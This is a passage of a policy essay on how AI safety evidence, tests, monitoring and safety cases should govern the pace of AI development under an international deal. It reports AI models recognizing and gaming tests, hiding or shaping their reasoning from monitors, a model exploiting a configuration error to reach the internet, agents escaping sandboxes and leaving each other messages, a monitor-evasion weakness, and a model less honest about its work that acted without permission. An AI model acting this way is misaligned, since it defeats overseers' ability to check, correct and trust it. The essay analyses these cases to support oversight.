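A low failure rate means less when an attacker can keep trying. In one OpenAI test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid malicious instructions in material it had to read, up from 96.23% for Sol. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Gray Swan, an outside company, used a harder set of attacks and estimated that attackers with 15 attempts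 per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27% against Sol.

Monitoring also needs to be tested. OpenAI told Astra to carry out hidden sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's systems while doing a real programming task. A monitor tuned to this setting, with access to everything, caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also has to rate whether a problem is urgent enough to call security staff, did less well. If a monitor detects a problem but rates it as less urgent than it is, staff may not be called in time to stop it.

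A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a gap, which engineers can try to close. When every attack fails, the result shows only that these attackers couldn't succeed with the skill, access and time they had. Similarly, OpenAI says that what its AI agents find when they look for misbehaviour depends on their resources and doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026).

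### What is a passed test worth?

Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. A test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would pass. Of the 900 safe ones, 810 would pass. The chance that a system is dangerous after passing is therefore

20 ÷ (20 + 810) = 2.4%.

If the system fails the test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 80 ÷ (80 + 90), or 47%. It is still slightly more likely to be safe, because safe systems are so much more common.

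The numbers change if the test becomes less reliable:

| Dangerous systems caught | Safe systems wrongly flagged | Chance of danger after a pass | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 40% | 10% | 6.9% | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 3.6% | 18% |

If dangerous systems often recognize the test, and it therefore catches only 40% of them, a pass lowers the probability that a system is dangerous only from 10% to 6.9%. A failure is no longer strong evidence of danger if safe systems often misbehave because they think the situation is just a game.

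The starting estimate matters as much as the test. Someone who thinks a system has a 50% chance of being dangerous would still put that chance at 18% after the system passed the better test. Two governments with different starting estimates could therefore accept the same results and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

More tests help if they have different weaknesses. Passing two independent tests of the better kind would leave a risk of 0.5%. But if half of dangerous systems recognized every test and always passed, while each test caught 80% of the rest, the risk would be 6.9% after one pass and 6.7% after two. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI argues that fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial audits give stronger evidence together than any of them alone. This is probably right, mainly because a system that recognizes an artificial test might still behave dangerously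 in ordinary work, where it can be observed.

Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems today's tests catch, because nobody has a large collection of systems already known to be dangerous. Researchers can train models to misbehave and see whether a test finds them, but those models may be easier to catch than one that developed bad goals on its own. Anthropic made a similar point about its own industry in November, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*: "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic also noted that scores can change with details such as the order of multiple-choice answers.

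How much a test shows also depends on the tester's access. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. A METR researcher who assessed risks at several AI companies describes having to choose questions in advance and then wait for official replies, which the companies could keep out of the published report. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking whether anyone knows of an unlocked door. The researcher therefore likes Plan A's proposal to make nearly all AI research public, which would make the same tests more informative.

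### When models recognize the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. It threatens decisions about release and safeguards as well as test scores, because the leading companies tie those decisions to test results, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They showed each model records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors. The score measures how well a model can tell tests from real uses when asked, which may differ from how often it does so unprompted.

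Models bring up being tested without prompting, and they do so increasingly often. Li and colleagues cite *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), which found that OpenAI's o3 model began reasoning about tests and grading during training that aimed only to improve its abilities. They also cite a rise from 20% to 80% in how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested over the course of its training. In Apollo's tests of Astra, the figure was 41.1% or 50.6%, depending on how much effort the model put into reasoning. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Inspectors on both sides of a deal would therefore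 face the same difficulty in testing models.

Apollo found low rates of misbehaviour in Astra but concluded that they were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that another outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the result is less reliable, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. By contrast, The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that a 2025 joint study by Apollo and OpenAI found that awareness of the test was one cause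 of better behaviour. Special training had cut covert misbehaviour in one model from about 13% to 0.4%, but some of that improvement may have occurred because the model recognized the test.

A blogger's small experiment in November suggests that the effect may be growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was a test of behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%, but cut Fable 5.2's from 34% to 7%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

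Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study published in November, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on the test of respecting barriers with their behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They respected the warning 61.3% of the time when they guessed correctly that they should, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The tests and real cases were only approximately matched, but the study is a good reason not to assume that every model behaves better when tested.

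The error can go either way, so evaluators can't correct for it by marking every model down. In AISI's simulations, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in them. The results would be much less worrying if it attacked outsiders only when it had correctly worked out that they weren't real. But AISI notes that models from other companies have wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before acting against real targets. A model that does harm only when it thinks nothing is real could therefore still do real harm by mistake.

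More realistic tests would help. When OpenAI replayed its employees' tasks in simulation, a judging model mistook the simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time, not far below the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the models in the original work. OpenAI warns that a setting that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so testers would have to keep improving their simulations as capabilities grew.

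Another approach is to change the model's internal state. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. It isn't clear how well this would work on a model that had learned to behave differently during tests without being trained to. Inspectors would also need controlled access to the model's weights, which Plan A would keep secret.

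### Reasoning that is harder to read

When a model gives a wrong answer, its actions alone may not show whether it failed on purpose (sandbagging) or made a mistake, but its written reasoning might. Monitorability is how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. It depends partly on whether the written reasoning contains the relevant facts.

OpenAI reports that this kind of evidence got weaker with Astra. Astra's reasoning is shorter than Sol's and more often leaves out information a monitor would need. Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI gave the models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra followed them in 60.9% of reasoning passages of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. A model that can shape its reasoning when instructed might also be able to keep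 information out of it.

Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that need long reasoning should still leave traces. But Astra can do more than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest the length of task it can manage this way may have increased about tenfold.

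Astra therefore behaved better than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests but gave people less evidence of why. OpenAI considered the better behaviour reason enough to release Astra. That may be right, but the behaviour is harder to confirm because Astra is harder to monitor. This is as if more systems in the earlier example had passed a test whose catch rate had fallen.

The problem extends beyond Astra. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Safety experts also worry about Astra's design, which does more of its processing internally. According to Fortune (2026), they are less worried about Astra itself than that other companies may take the idea further, until nobody can read their models' reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design isn't the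 reason for Astra's greater control over its reasoning. If OpenAI is right, a ban on hidden reasoning would not be enough to keep models' reasoning useful as evidence, because a model could keep writing its thoughts in plain English while the text became less informative.

### Evidence from one level to the next

The best evidence about how AI behaves at a given level of capability comes from building AI at that level. But governments have to decide whether to allow it before that evidence exists, so they must rely on trends and on evidence from weaker systems, both of which can miss a sudden change. For example, Sol's failures in Zero Energy gave little warning that its successor would succeed almost every time.

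Evidence about a stronger system can be applied to a weaker one more safely than the reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses this reasoning. Anthropic had already judged its more capable Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and it found no new concerning tendencies in Opus 5. This reasoning is sensible, though a less capable model can still have worse tendencies. A deal that raises the capability ceiling needs evidence about systems that people understand to apply to stronger ones that they haven't built.

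Some kinds of evidence should hold up better than others as models become more capable. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building doesn't depend on the AI's capability, although the AI might still persuade the building's guards to help it. A monitor that relies on a model being unable to disguise its reasoning may fail once the model learns to disguise it. Good behaviour in tests falls somewhere in between. Astra's improvement over Sol shows that behaviour doesn't always get worse as capability grows, but a more capable model is also better able to recognize that it is being tested.

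Developers can test a model in a locked-down setting before they give it real work. OpenAI now requires Astra-class models to pass alignment tests before its own staff may use them, and then restricts their use for an initial period. With tests like these, the parties to a deal could learn a lot about risk without releasing a dangerous system. They would still have to trust the containment, and someone could steal the weights. Training also carries risk, since OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other messages during training two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

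With smaller steps in capability, the parties don't have to extrapolate as far from each test result. Suppose that a safeguard stops working at some unknown level of capability, and that the parties test it after every step. On average, they would be half a step past the point of failure at the first test that could reveal it. If each test has an independent 80% chance of revealing the failure, they would go another quarter of a step on average before noticing, or three quarters of a step in total. With a 40% chance, the total would be two steps. To be equally safe with the weaker test, they would need steps about three eighths as large.

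This works only if the next test has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If the AI had learned to recognize all the tests, the parties could take many small steps past the danger point and see nothing wrong. Smaller steps also mean more false alarms. With a 10% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65% over ten tests of safe systems and 94% over 27. Tests also take time to build. If every step needed a new one that took as long as Zero Energy, ten steps would take more than four years unless teams prepared several tests at once.

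Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on limited evidence may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this dilemma a year earlier. Since then, according to Bengio and colleagues, reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them.

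In a race, companies keep building stronger systems while governments wait for evidence, but under a deal the parties could hold the ceiling where it is until the evidence arrives. The main danger of waiting would then be that the deal failed in the meantime. At the 7% yearly risk from earlier, a six-month wait would carry about a 3.5% chance of that. If researchers used the six months to improve a test so that it caught 80% of dangerous systems instead of 40%, then with a 10% prior, the chance of approving a dangerous system by mistake would fall from 6% to 2%. The wait would be only just worthwhile if the end of the deal were as bad as approving a dangerous system, and clearly worthwhile if it were half as bad. The parties would have taken the 3.5% risk for nothing if dangerous systems recognized the new test as easily as the old one.

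## How should evidence change the pace?

A better test is useful only if the parties have agreed what to do with its results. Otherwise they would have to negotiate after every test, when each government would already know which decision it preferred. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. One of the plan's authors replied that countries would have to muddle through case by case, but that even this would be a significant improvement on the status quo.

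The simplest rule is a fixed timetable that raises the capability ceiling on agreed dates. Nobody would have to interpret evidence, so the parties would have less to argue about. But the ceiling would rise on schedule even if AI systems had just escaped from their data centres.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds. They test each model for particular dangerous abilities and add safeguards if it has them. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. It then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The companies' policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards aren't good enough, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

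The parties could instead require a safety case before each step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report in which the developer makes an organized argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting where people will use it. The developer could not take the next step until reviewers accepted the argument.

Or the parties could keep weighing the danger of the next step against the danger of waiting, as in the earlier model.

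These rules often disagree:

| Rule | Alarming results, weak mitigations | Alarming results, strong mitigations | Reassuring results from weak tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed timetable | Go ahead on the set date | Go ahead on the set date | Go ahead on the set date |
| Capability thresholds | Stop until the safeguards improve | Go ahead with the safeguards | Go ahead, because no test has found a dangerous ability |
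| Safety case | Stop | Go ahead where there is good evidence that the safeguards hold | Stop until the tests improve |
| Balance of risks | Stop, unless waiting looks even worse | Take a smaller step | Wait if a better test will be ready soon |

A system that fails a test can be less likely to cause serious harm than one that passes, if its mitigations are stronger. In the earlier example, a system that failed the better test had a 47% chance of being dangerous, and one that passed the weaker test had a 6.9% chance. Suppose that strong mitigations stop 90% of dangerous systems from doing serious harm, and weak ones stop 20%. The system that failed then has a 38% chance of causing serious harm with weak mitigations, but a 4.7% chance with strong ones. That is slightly lower than the 5.5% chance for the system that passed, if that system has weak mitigations. Most threshold rules would still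 impose heavy requirements on the developer of the first system and none on the developer of the second.

These numbers depend on people knowing how well the mitigations work. If the mitigations turned out to be 60% effective instead of 90%, the risk from the system with alarming results would be 19%.

### Who has to prove what?

Under capability thresholds, development continues until somebody finds a danger, so weak tests favour the developer. A safety-case rule instead requires the developer to show that its system is safe enough, which weak tests make harder. This suits a deal better, because developers know most about their own systems and can pay for better tests. But if reviewers demanded near certainty, the rule would amount to a halt.

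The parties could avoid this by approving a system for some uses and not others. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties a safety case to a given context. The same model might be safe enough for alignment research in a locked-down data centre but not for customers with internet access. The parties could then get some of the benefits of a more capable system while collecting the evidence needed for wider use.

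OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use. Safety cases are harder to make for AI, though, and OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

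OpenAI's guidelines call for evidence about how the training shapes the model's behaviour, whether containment would hold and whether monitors would detect misbehaviour. 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone else at the company then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims.

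Suppose that each of three reviewers spots 40% of bad safety cases and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and that any one of them can veto a case. If they judge independently, they will stop 78% of the bad cases and 27% of the good ones. But if all three work for a company that wants to release the model, they may well overlook the same problems. Under a deal, at least one veto should belong to somebody who gains nothing from going ahead.

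The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express notes in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI also described safety reviews for those later stages.

### How big a step, and how long a wait?

A safety case has to cover a step of a definite size. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that engineers on a single national AI project run by the US government report on risks whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grows by a set amount. AI companies' own policies called for tests at every doubling (OpenAI), fourfold increase (Anthropic) or sixfold increase (Google DeepMind).

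If effective compute grew tenfold a year, OpenAI's rule would call for tests every 3.6 months, Anthropic's every 7.2 months and DeepMind's every 9.3 months. The smallest steps are safest if the tests are ready in time. But AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy test, so a test that took as long would delay every step under OpenAI's rule unless teams built several in advance.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also require reports at regular intervals and whenever a model showed a listed ability. She recommends setting the level that triggers a report well below the one that triggers a pause, which gives leaders time to decide before the pause level is reached.

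In November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested marking the steps with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models below 0.8 have shown transformative abilities in hacking and mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

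He therefore wants developers to agree on limits that they won't cross until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading models' written reasoning. Developers would then have to stop at the limit even if no test had found a danger, which ordinary thresholds don't require. But perplexity is an incomplete measure. A model that reasons for longer can become more capable without predicting text any better, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes. OpenAI's scores also come from its own internal code, so outsiders would need its help to reproduce them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress, which seems about right.

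How long the parties should wait before the next step depends on how quickly its risk is falling. If the deal has a 7% chance of ending each year, it has about a 0.6% chance of ending during one more month of waiting. If the deal ending would be half as bad as losing control of AI, that chance is as bad as a 0.3 percentage point increase in the risk of losing control. So the parties should keep waiting as long as another month of tests and repairs would lower the risk of the next step by more than 0.3 percentage points.

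Suppose a step carries a 10% risk, and each month's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The parties would wait about 11 months and go ahead once the risk had fallen to 3%. If the deal had only a 2% yearly chance of ending, they would wait almost two years and go ahead at about 0.8%. But if nobody is working to lower the risk, waiting longer gains nothing, and the parties must decide whether to take the step at all.

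Judging each step by itself can also mislead. Ten steps that each carry a 3% risk have a combined risk of about 26%, and ten waits of 11 months would take more than nine years. The parties would need a limit on the total risk, and the work done before each step would have to make later steps safer too.

### When should the ceiling come down?

If systems that people already use turn out to be dangerous, the ceiling needs to be lowered, not just held. The clearest reason to lower it would be the failure of a safeguard that the safety case relied on. Another would be a new kind of misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

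OpenAI did this on a small scale before the attack on Hugging Face became public. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw failures that its tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A deal could similarly confine a suspect system to a locked-down research centre before withdrawing it entirely.

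Stopping has to be quicker than restarting. Under OpenAI's August rules, when a monitor reports that a model has probably broken through an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A deal might let any party order a short stop but require everyone's agreement to restart. To discourage false accusations, the stop could expire after a few weeks unless the party that ordered it produced evidence. A government that stopped its rival would also stop its own companies, because the ceiling is shared.

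Warnings must also reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Lowering the capability ceiling gets harder with time, as businesses come to depend on systems that the new ceiling would prohibit. Withdrawing a model also can't fully reverse its development, because researchers would still know how to build it and thieves might already have its weights.

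### When the deal itself is in trouble

Inspectors might be turned away from a data centre, or find that chips had disappeared from the records. In the earlier model, such signs raise the estimated yearly risk that the deal fails or a covert project overtakes it, and a higher risk favours moving faster. If the parties have less time than they thought, they should do as much safety work as possible before it runs out.

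But the model gives only a weak reason to go beyond top-expert level. Suppose a suspicious discovery persuades one government that the yearly risk to the deal is 12% instead of 7%. At that risk, the chance of finishing the safety work is 53% if AI goes beyond top-expert level and 51% if it stays there. Going beyond also raises the chance that people lose control before the work is done, from 5.5% to 30%.

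Even this small advantage of going beyond top-expert level depends on assuming that the end of the deal is certain to be a disaster. If the deal's end turns out well half the time, staying at top-expert level gives a 73% chance of a good outcome and going beyond it gives 62%. With the model's other numbers unchanged, going beyond is then never the better choice, however fragile the deal is. A fragile deal is a much better argument for moving from today's level towards top-expert level, because in that range more capable AI speeds up safety work a lot and adds less danger.

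A leader who already wants to go faster will find it convenient to argue that other countries' covert projects justify it. Evidence of such projects would often come from spies, so the government that had it couldn't publish it, and rivals couldn't check it. If that government then sped up, its rivals might reasonably conclude that the deal was failing and speed up too.

The parties can guard against this by first responding in ways that make the deal safer, such as inspecting suspected sites, stopping chip deliveries or imposing sanctions. They should still require a safety case for the next step, because discovering a covert project would not make the next AI system allowed under the deal any safer. If they decide to accept more risk, they should say how much and why, so that the claim that the deal is failing doesn't become a reason to skip the tests.

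### What companies did in 2026

Evidence changed the pace several times in 2026 without any deal. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to learn how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Its new monitoring also required roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, an overhead that a company in a race would rather avoid.

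In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack the repaired systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause may have been long enough to repair the containment, but it was probably too short to learn why the model had tried to get out.

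OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. The day before, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had said that a pilot review earlier in the year found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

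OpenAI also shelved the release of a separate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This is the clearest case of a model's behaviour, and not just its capability, stopping a release. The decision kept the model from customers but seems to have done little to slow progress, since OpenAI planned to train new models from the same base and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

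Anthropic's record shows that a written promise may be a poor guide to what a company will do. In February it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. But in the summer it paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Competition makes such restraint harder. Mowshowitz argued that after OpenAI shelved its model, Anthropic had a clear enough lead to hold back its own larger models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. A deal would make that kind of bargain easier to keep, because each side could check whether the other was waiting.

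Since October, OpenAI has made safety review a more regular part of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says a model needs one review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. However, OpenAI still makes the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, but they would be writing standards for themselves.

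### Who would judge?

Under Plan A, each country would judge its own companies' safety cases, and the others would examine the same research and object if they disagreed. This depends on how much outsiders can see. One of the plan's co-authors estimates how much safety information, weighted by its importance for decisions, would reach the wider world:

| Level of openness | What outsiders would get | Decision-relevant information |
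| --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Almost all training code and algorithms | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports from isolated auditors | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | An occasional yes-or-no signal | 0% |

These are rough guesses, but they help explain why Plan A accepts so much leakage to cheaters. The same author estimates that moving from filtered to total transparency would give outsiders another 50 points of decision-relevant information and cheaters another 14 points of usable progress. The author thinks better decisions could be worth giving up several years of slowdown.

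How much outsiders can learn also limits the choice of rule. A fixed timetable would work even if they learned nothing. If the rule relied on safety cases, algorithmic security would force outsiders to take the auditors' word that a case was sound, and national regulators would struggle to check that they were all applying the same standard. METR experienced some of this isolation in an exercise where one employee spent three weeks hiding from his own manager how the work was going.

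Governments would keep their intelligence about covert projects secret even if everything else were public, so outsiders could check the evidence for slowing down much more easily than some of the evidence for speeding up.

Regulators might also have too much to read. The commenter who imagined an American regulator with 200 staff also had it handling complaints about biased European models, persuasive Brazilian models and an ocean data centre that harms fish. If 20 companies each submitted four safety cases a year, and each case took five reviewers six months, the cases would occupy all 200 staff and leave nobody to handle the complaints.

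Plan A proposes letting universities, independent auditors and rival companies do much of the checking. Rival companies have the expertise and a motive to find mistakes. Putting the burden of proof on developers also helps, because a developer whose case is incomplete has to wait, and the regulator doesn't have to prove anything in a hurry. Larger steps in capability would mean fewer cases, but each would be harder to judge. If the regulator fell behind, companies would press it to approve cases faster, so it would need enough staff before the deal started.

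A more serious worry is that people will interpret the evidence to suit themselves. One critic points out that in the failures described in Plan A's appendix, monitoring works but people explain away the warnings. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve weak safety cases because they want to succeed, and a leader convinces himself that it is time to scale ahead. The critic proposes that decision-makers publicly commit to standards such as telling the truth even when it hurts them. That could do some good, but a leader who explains away warnings could probably find reasons to break the commitment as well.

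It would help more if the parties wrote down before each test which results would make them stop. They could also publish dissent reports, and keep the people who estimate the risks separate from those who manage them, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. American and Chinese reviewers would have good reason to look for faults in the safety cases of each other's companies. But if both governments wanted to raise the ceiling, neither would gain much by pointing out the other's mistakes.
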